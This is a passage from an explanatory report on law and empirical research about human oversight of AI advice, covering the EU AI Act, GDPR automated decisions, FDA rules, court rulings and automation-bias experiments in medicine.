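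### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court has considered the argument that users can check an AI system's answers for themselves. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results and had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court's judgment of 28 May 2026 prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews contained new wording, that they included claims found in no source, and that treating them like ordinary search results would have left victims without a remedy.

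Google argued that users were responsible for checking the results, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court rejected this argument because the overviews were self-contained statements that gave no hint of other interpretations or unreliable content. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* adds that the court thought Google's defence undermined the feature by implying that the overviews were largely untrustworthy.

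The ruling has limited force when the user is a professional. It is a preliminary injunction from a regional court, and the publishers were the subjects of the false statements, not people who had relied on them. A publisher can't stop strangers from believing what they read about it, whereas a radiologist has the training and a legal duty to assess the scan herself, and a developer can design its product on that basis. The ruling also concerned who was responsible for a statement, not who should compensate a patient for a decision that someone else made after reading it.

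The court's remark about Google's defence is easier to apply to a product like a bleed detector. A developer that sells the detector by advertising its accuracy can't convincingly tell a court that no sensible radiologist would have relied on the result.

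## The view that human oversight should be regulated in advance

Lawsuits over AI advice come late and help few of the people harmed. The families in the nH Predict case knew that software had played a part, but they have waited more than two years for a trial. A loan applicant whom a bank rejects because of a faulty credit score often doesn't know that software was involved, and the loss may be too small to interest a lawyer.

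Supporters of regulation in advance therefore want the law to ensure that human review works before anyone relies on it. If a radiologist has 40 seconds per scan and doesn't know which scanners cause errors in the bleed detector, her sign-off doesn't protect patients, and a rule about who pays afterwards won't give her more time. A court mostly deals with the patient who sued, but a regulator can require changes that help every later patient.

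In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, human review was not a real check on the software. The tax authority's software scored applications for risk, and civil servants reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewers were given no information about why an application had scored highly. Harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm to families, but reviewers who don't know the reason for a score are poorly placed to notice that it is wrong.

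*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also defends oversight for reasons besides catching errors. It argues that a person can consider circumstances that a program ignores, such as a failing student who is caring for younger siblings. It also argues that since software can't be liable, a human overseer gives the law someone to hold responsible. That last argument needs care, because an overseer with no real control could be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, which Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

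### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight rules to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment or decisions about public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

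Article 14, whose text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer must build some measures into the system and may leave others for the deployer to carry out. Together they must enable the overseer to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean for a bleed detector |
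|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | The manual gives the miss rate for each type of scanner |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The software asks for the radiologist's own reading before it displays a result |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen highlights the suspicious region and explains what a score of 0.8 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The radiologist can file a report that contradicts the flag |
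| Interrupt or stop the system | The hospital can switch off the detector without losing access to the scans |

Article 14 sets an exact rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, although it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An inspector can easily find out whether two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they checked it.

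Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. Six months is short for medicine, where a patient may discover a missed tumour years later. Unless other rules required the hospital to keep the log, the best evidence of what the radiologist saw may be gone by then.

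The requirement that overseers have "authority" could prove the most useful part of Article 26. Employees have little authority if their managers punish them for departing from the software's advice, however competent and well trained they are.

A developer or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fine doesn't go to the patient, but a breach of Article 14 might trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect.

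### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
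|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row is a large exception. According to the preamble, it depends on when the developer sold the first unit of a particular model. A company that launches a bleed detector in July 2028 could therefore keep selling identical copies to private hospitals for years without complying with Article 14. Most developers update their software often, so the scope of the exception will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

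The Digital Omnibus may reduce what Article 14 requires of medical software, although it did not change the wording of either article. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because other product laws already give equivalent protection. It can do this for most of the developer's duties, including Article 14. It cannot do so for Article 26, so hospitals will have to provide competent overseers even if the Commission relaxes the rules on how developers design for them.

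A related duty already applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required developers and deployers to address "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Originally, they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it. The European Union has now replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and the new text adds that nobody has to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the preamble, the EU made the change because the old rule burdened smaller businesses.

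The change probably matters most for everyday tools. A law firm whose staff use a general chatbot for research can now satisfy Article 4 with a reasonable training course, even if the staff learn little from it. But for high-risk systems, Article 26 will eventually require competent overseers.

### When a human sign-off counts as a decision

Data protection law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

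Because of the word "solely", the rule looks easy to avoid by paying someone to approve whatever the software produces. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It also notes that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left out systems that only advised a person, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems in this way.

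The EU's Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which would reveal only the score and an outline of its method. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

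Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying even if the bank's employee had real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, a bank could appoint a trained overseer with full authority, comply with the AI Act, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The ruling is sensible because it considers what happens in practice and not just who signs. But the rate of agreement with the software is an imperfect guide to whether people are using their own judgment. If loan officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, they may be copying the software, or they may have examined every file and found that those 990 were bad risks. Finding out which would require looking at how long the officers spent, what information they had besides the score, and what they did when the score was clearly wrong. A Dutch appeal court did something like this in 2023, when Uber drivers challenged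 the company's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. It concluded that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify, because an organisation no longer needs one of the EU's exceptions unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. It must instead tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

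A British bank therefore gains less from pretending that a token reviewer makes the decision, since it could often automate the decision openly and offer these safeguards. That seems better than paying someone to click "approve", provided that whoever hears a later complaint is free to reach a different decision.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court trusted judges to use risk scores only within limits. COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned this before sending him to prison for six years. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The higher court allowed judges to keep using such scores, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain what else supports the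 sentence.

The court required the score to come with written warnings that the program's maker keeps its method secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as too risky. A judge who reads them has good reason to be cautious but still can't work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high. No one can check the judge's statement that the score made no difference, though the judge may have sincerely believed it.

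### The FDA's rule on decision support

In American medicine, a professional's ability to check the software helps to decide whether the FDA regulates it at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
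3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose and intended patients, how its method works, what data it is based on, and how it performed in clinical testing. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The FDA doesn't expect a professional to be able to do this kind of review when a decision is urgent, so software for emergencies will usually remain a device.

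The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about software that offers only one recommendation, partly because of automation bias. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to invent alternatives that no doctor should choose, but a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking than a list from which the doctor must choose.

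A bleed detector fails the first condition because it analyses images, so the FDA regulates it even if it gives clear reasons for its results. A program that reads a patient's notes, recommends an antibiotic and cites the relevant guideline could be exempt from the device rules.

The EU requires high-risk systems to allow effective oversight as well as meet requirements for accuracy and testing. In the US, by contrast, software can be exempt from FDA examination if a doctor is able to review its recommendations. This exemption works well when the doctor reads the guideline behind a recommendation. However, it depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, and a busy doctor may rarely read the guideline. In that case, neither the doctor nor the FDA will have checked the recommendation, and the doctor will find it hard to argue in court that she had no means of checking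 it.

### Duties to make people aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they think the drafters handled it badly. Automation bias has many causes, including tiredness, workload, training and the design of the screen. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, and the hospital controls most of the rest, yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the developer's duties.

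One proposal is to read Article 26 of the EU AI Act in light of Article 14, so that an overseer counts as "competent" only if the deployer has made them aware of automation bias. This interpretation is reasonable, but a hospital facing a fine would reply that the legislature named automation bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

Developers may also add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and assume that is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it isn't, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. A breach would be difficult to prove, though. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrongly accepted result doesn't establish bias, since a careful person could have made the same mistake. Proof would normally require many decisions or an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the records. The expert's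 task would be easy if the log showed that a radiologist approved 300 results in a row after five seconds each, but a log showing 90 seconds each would be very weak evidence.

In some fields, people also disagree about what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a recruitment system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The developer has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the best group's rate, but the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the developer's measure, but inviting one more woman would have removed the difference, so the overseer may reasonably see no discrimination. EU discrimination law doesn't adopt the developer's threshold. Without an agreed correct answer, it is hard to say that an overseer who accepts the list shows automation bias.

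Warnings can also make people trust AI too little. A developer that wants to avoid fines might warn beside every result that it could be wrong, and radiologists might respond by dismissing correct flags, which is the error in the original scan case. Article 14 names over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a developer has more reason to worry about over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would cover both errors and could change as the evidence does.

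*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a more general enforcement problem. Article 14 requires that a person be *able* to override the system, but a regulator can mostly see only whether the company appointed and trained someone. A company can do both and still have no one who would notice an error. The paper mainly models contractual penalties for failed oversight, and its author runs a compliance firm.

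Classification raises the same difficulty. Under Article 6(3), a developer can decide for itself that an Annex III system isn't high-risk because, for example, it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may give such a system a great deal of influence. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, as credit scoring does. Bauer writes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

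### Green's objection

Ben Green made a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green argued that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most of the evidence suggests they cannot. If so, the rules do harm as well as failing to help, because an official who doubts that a risk score is accurate enough to use can adopt it anyway, on the grounds that a caseworker will have the final say. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this a "loophole" that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

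*Loomis* fits this account. The Wisconsin court knew that nobody had validated COMPAS for the state's population, but it allowed the scores partly because a judge would weigh them against other evidence. If the law had not treated the judge as a safeguard, the court would have had to ask whether the program was good enough.

Experiments can test whether people catch AI errors, but it is harder to test the claim that oversight rules make poor tools seem legitimate and so encourage agencies to buy them. Agencies also bought poor risk-scoring tools where no oversight rule existed, so it isn't clear how many purchases the rules have encouraged. The effect is still plausible, because an agency can easily promise that a person will review the output.

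Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires a sound product as well as human oversight. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met them. A tool as poorly validated as COMPAS was in Wisconsin should fail those requirements, at least on paper. Green's criticism is stronger against rules that rely mainly on the human for protection, such as Article 22 of the GDPR or the FDA's exemption.

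In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a different defence. They accept that people often miss errors, and that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. But they think critics and regulators focus too much on the person looking at a single result. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they assign the work to people across an organisation.

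Corrêa and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist reviews each flag and makes the urgent decision, a senior radiologist audits a sample of diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's accuracy. Together, the auditor and safety officer could spot a pattern that the first radiologist would miss, and have the software withdrawn or retrained. This meets much of Green's objection for repeated errors, but it doesn't help the first few patients, who still depend on the first radiologist. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for saying too little about how organisations should arrange oversight, so a hospital could comply with Article 26 without having such an audit.

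### Proving that oversight works before adoption

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject the algorithm. A caseworker's signature would count as a safeguard only if the agency had shown that caseworkers catch errors.

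The AI Act partly follows this approach. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks that score borrowers must assess the effects of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, and the deployer must send the results to a regulator. But the deployer doesn't have to show that the measures work, and nobody has to approve them. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office will supply a template questionnaire. This will save time but may encourage standard answers.

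*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the practical choice as between checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which are slow and tied to a particular setting. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

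To test whether radiologists catch a bleed detector's errors, a hospital could mix old scans that the software misread into their practice sessions, at a normal pace and without saying which they are. If the radiologists caught 16 errors in 20 of these scans, their rate would be 80%, but with so few scans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 160 caught in 200 scans, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. The hospital would also need radiologists to read the same scans without the software, to find out whether using it had made them worse. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of this testing after a major software update or a large change in workload.

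A dentist with a few hundred patients couldn't run such a test, though a big hospital could. The developer could run the main test at several sites and publish the results, leaving each deployer to confirm that its own staff work under similar conditions. If the radiologists in the test had three minutes per scan and a hospital allows one, the published result is weak evidence about that hospital. Regulators could start with systems that are widely used and can cause serious harm, where the cost of a test is small compared with the number of people it protects.

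Green's proposal also covers only governments. Private hospitals don't answer to voters as governments do, so a medical regulator would have to take the place of public review, much as it already does for new drugs.

A tool shouldn't be banned automatically because the people overseeing it fail to catch its errors in a test. Radiologists might catch few of a detector's errors while their patients still do better with the detector than without it, and banning it would then lead to more deaths. The hospital could adopt the detector because patients do better with it, but should stop describing the radiologist as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. It would need some other protection, such as a second scan for high-risk patients, and there would be less reason to hold the radiologist legally responsible for the errors she missed.

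## Whether people can catch an AI system's errors

A duty to check AI output protects patients only if reviewers catch some of the errors, and it is fair to reviewers only if they have a realistic chance of catching them. If radiologists catch nearly all the errors of an AI tool that detects bleeding on scans, one who misses an error probably did something wrong, and holding her responsible gives others a reason to look carefully. If they catch few, blaming her does little to protect later patients, and the case for holding the hospital or the developer responsible is stronger. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that human review isn't always as consistent and effective as assumed.

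### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias has several causes, and most of them affect conscientious people too. People search less once they have an answer, so a radiologist who sees an arrow on one part of a scan may check the rest more quickly. They also anchor on the first answer and interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it. If "no bleed" is already on the screen, the radiologist is more likely to see a faint bright patch as a flaw in the image.

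Accurate software makes it harder for the people checking it to stay attentive. Suppose a detector's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong, is 0.5%. A radiologist who reads 20 cleared scans a day will see a wrong one about once every ten working days. On most days a careful second look changes nothing, and if she misses the error, she may never hear about it.

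Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people may accept AI output without checking it when a task demands more time and thought than they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. This is a problem for the law because people check least when a wrong answer is hardest to spot.

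Disagreeing with an AI system takes more work than agreeing with it. A radiologist who accepts the system's result can sign the report and move on, but if she rejects it, she may have to call a colleague, order another scan and explain her decision later.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In 2023 a team from Peking University Third Hospital published an experiment that measured how AI advice both helped and harmed clinicians' diagnoses. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked at MRI scans of 200 knees and decided whether a ligament had ruptured. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI advice and once without, at least 14 days apart, and the researchers randomly decided which came first. They warned the clinicians not to rely completely on the software and displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis.

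With the software, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The team counted automation bias only when a clinician had been right unaided and then gave a wrong answer with wrong advice. This happened 132 times in 8,000 readings and accounted for 45.5% of the 290 errors that clinicians made with AI. Correct advice fixed a clinician's wrong answer 833 times. The published results allow a fuller breakdown:

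| The software | The clinician without AI | Share of readings | How often the clinician was right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.2% | Over 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.7% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 7.0% | 76% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | About 40% |

The software alone was right about 91% of the time, so the clinicians and the software together did better than either separately. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding aim of human oversight, harder to achieve than catching errors. But the software also made clinicians worse on the scans it got wrong, which they answered correctly 77% of the time without it and 67% with it.

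The 45.5% figure probably overstates the software's influence. The last row of the table shows that clinicians sometimes changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the advice was wrong, so some of them were inconsistent on hard scans. Inconsistency may also explain some of the 132 changes from right to wrong.

AI advice both helped and harmed non-specialists the most. On average, correct advice fixed 36 of a non-specialist's 200 answers, and wrong advice spoiled between four and five. For specialists in sports medicine, correct advice fixed about four answers and wrong advice spoiled fewer than two. Non-specialists' average reading time also fell from 16.1 seconds to 8.9, while specialists' time hardly changed. The drop is consistent with non-specialists searching less, though faster readings aren't necessarily worse.

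None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the software had misled them. A professional's sincere testimony that AI advice didn't influence her is therefore weak evidence in court.

### Doctors trained to use chatbots

Training did not solve the problem in a 2025 trial of physicians in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

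The physicians who received the flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. The gap was presumably wider on the three cases with inserted errors, since the other three had none. Use of the chatbot was optional, and about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

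### How far experience protects

The evidence on whether experience helps people catch AI errors is mixed. In an earlier mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

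*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a more reassuring result for experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain-vessel scans with and without AI. When the software wrongly flagged a scan, inexperienced readers were less likely to rate it "unremarkable"; they gave that rating 19 times out of 30 without AI and seven times with it. Very experienced readers gave it 19 times both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography result suggests they aren't.

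A court should therefore be wary of assuming that a senior radiologist must have been careless to miss the software's mistake, and warier still with a junior doctor reading scans overnight. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, points out that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and are also the most vulnerable to wrong ones. Taking the tool away from them would prevent wrong alerts from misleading them, but they would also lose the help of correct ones.

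### What reduces over-reliance

A common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial of 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions. Clinicians who gave their own opinion first averaged 82%, and those who saw the AI's first averaged 85%. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups did better than the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources.

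The trial was not designed to measure how often clinicians caught planted errors, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from judging a case before seeing the AI's advice. But its results don't suggest that the order greatly affects accuracy. A first opinion may be more valuable as a record of what the doctor thought, and it may also affect how jurors see the case.

Showing users how reliable the software is worked in one trial but gave disappointing results in another. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the planted-error design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could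 be small.

The traffic-light rating in that trial was an average from three other AI models, so it showed physicians which answers those models rated as doubtful but could not have helped them catch an error that all the models shared. The trial also combined two measures, so its results don't show whether the general accuracy figure would have worked alone. In the knee experiment, clinicians saw the software's confidence and a coloured bar, and had heard that low-confidence results were unreliable, but they still made more mistakes on the low-confidence scans.

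The effect of training is harder to estimate because every physician in the two planted-error trials had taken a course, so neither trial had an untrained group for comparison. The first trial shows only that a serious problem remained after 20 hours of training.

Explaining the software's advice has also produced mixed results. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed hospital patients using deliberately biased software. The bad advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the software reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

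Written reasoning looks more promising. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of AI advice in radiology cases. A step-by-step explanation improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI support, and by 7.2% compared with an AI answer without an explanation. This makes sense because a doctor can compare each step with the patient's history, whereas a highlighted region shows which part of the image influenced the software but not why it reached its conclusion. But a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may be as persuasive as one for a right diagnosis.

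Another option is to hide advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had given no diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to do harm. Cases of automation bias would have fallen by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, and the number of corrected mistakes by only 3.2%. But total errors would have fallen by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The estimate is optimistic, because the team chose which advice to withhold from the same readings it used to measure the benefit.

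Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explored a similar strategy for predictions that may be less accurate for some groups of patients. Withholding advice has an advantage over warnings because it doesn't depend on a tired person remembering to be sceptical. Only the developer or the hospital can withhold it.

### When the software is better than the person

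A person who overrides software can remove its errors or add new ones. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that the user corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the user replaces with a wrong answer. Human review improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

In the knee experiment, the software was wrong on about 9% of scans, and clinicians corrected 67% of those errors. They rejected or spoiled only about 0.7% of the correct outputs. Their review therefore removed errors on about 6% of all scans and added them on fewer than 1%. If the software had been wrong on only 1% of scans, the same behaviour would have added about as many errors as it removed. With even more accurate software, it would have added more than it removed.

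The best-known evidence for this pattern is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) explains that adding AI helped where people were the stronger partner, while adding people lowered performance where the AI was stronger. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine.

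Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Newer models have made it more pressing to know whether people can catch an AI system's errors. In a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. The study gave the model only text and tested it alone, so the result doesn't show how well a doctor using it would have done.

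In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics notes that two of the four have financial interests in AI healthcare companies. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases.

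John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said physicians "have to be in the loop" (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji was also cautious, citing medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. A better score on a diagnostic test does not guarantee healthier patients.

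Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed brain bleed can be far worse than an unnecessary second scan. A radiologist who adds five false alarms and catches one dangerous problem the software missed has lowered accuracy but may still have done more good than harm. As software improves, doctors should therefore review its results selectively, concentrating on serious risks, patients unlike those in the training data, and facts the software didn't have. A duty to form an independent view of every result and act on that view could make patients worse off.

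### From experiments to daily practice

The direction of the effect in these experiments is probably right, but the percentages don't transfer well to a working hospital. The software was wrong on 9% of the knee scans and 30% of the later mammograms, and the researchers planted errors in half of the chatbot cases. Where errors are rarer, users may be less alert. But a doctor who uses the same tool for two years, rather than 75 minutes, may learn its weaknesses.

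The stakes also differ, because a wrong answer about a knee in the experiment could not harm a patient or expose a participant to a lawsuit. The experiments don't test whether fear of liability might make doctors more attentive in practice or lead them to follow the software because that seems easier to defend.

Experiments on AI advice also simplify the doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of reliance and accuracy often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. A wrong label may do no harm if the doctor would order the same test anyway.

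Hospitals could fill part of this gap by comparing the AI result, the doctor's report and the diagnosis that later tests confirmed. This wouldn't find every missed bleed, because some patients never have another test. It would still show whether a hospital's doctors, with their usual workload and software, correct more errors than they add.

### The reasonable overseer

If people can't reliably catch certain errors, the law could judge whether an overseer acted reasonably by what attentive people can actually do. Htin makes this argument in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal. Attention declines when people passively monitor software that is usually right. According to Htin, a regulator that requires a task humans can't reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty, and the human becomes a "liability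 sponge" for the system's faults.

Htin connects this to the Learned Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm. If software detects patterns that no human can see, the burden of verifying its output "approaches infinity", so failing to verify it can't be negligent. This argument holds for such software but not for most bleed detectors, because a radiologist can usually see the bleed on the scan.

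Htin would shift much of the duty to organisations. Deployers would have to design the work around human attention, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score, and train staff on how the system fails. If AI caused unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The experiments support putting these duties on organisations, since individuals seem to do badly when they are only told to be careful. They give less support to any particular design, as the trial of having people judge first illustrates.

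An overseer also needs a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people without specialist training supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Some could choose between two, four or six actions, while others could only approve or reject a single action. Those given a single action felt less responsible for a crash, but both groups held the developer equally responsible. This suggests that a sign-off with no alternative won't produce the sense of responsibility that oversight rules depend on, though it doesn't settle who should be liable.

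A forgiving standard could reward inattention. If the law excuses lapses as natural, a radiologist might avoid liability by paying less attention than her colleagues. Htin's example of attention failing during passive monitoring is a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television show. But deciding to put on a show is different from having one's mind wander after an hour of watching the road, and the law can excuse a wandering mind without excusing that decision.

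The standard should therefore be what *attentive* people achieve, and usual practice is a poor guide to that. If every radiologist in a department approves results after five seconds, their low rate of catching errors shows only that the whole department is careless. A better benchmark would be how often competent radiologists catch the error when they are tested, with enough time, on scans that the software misread.

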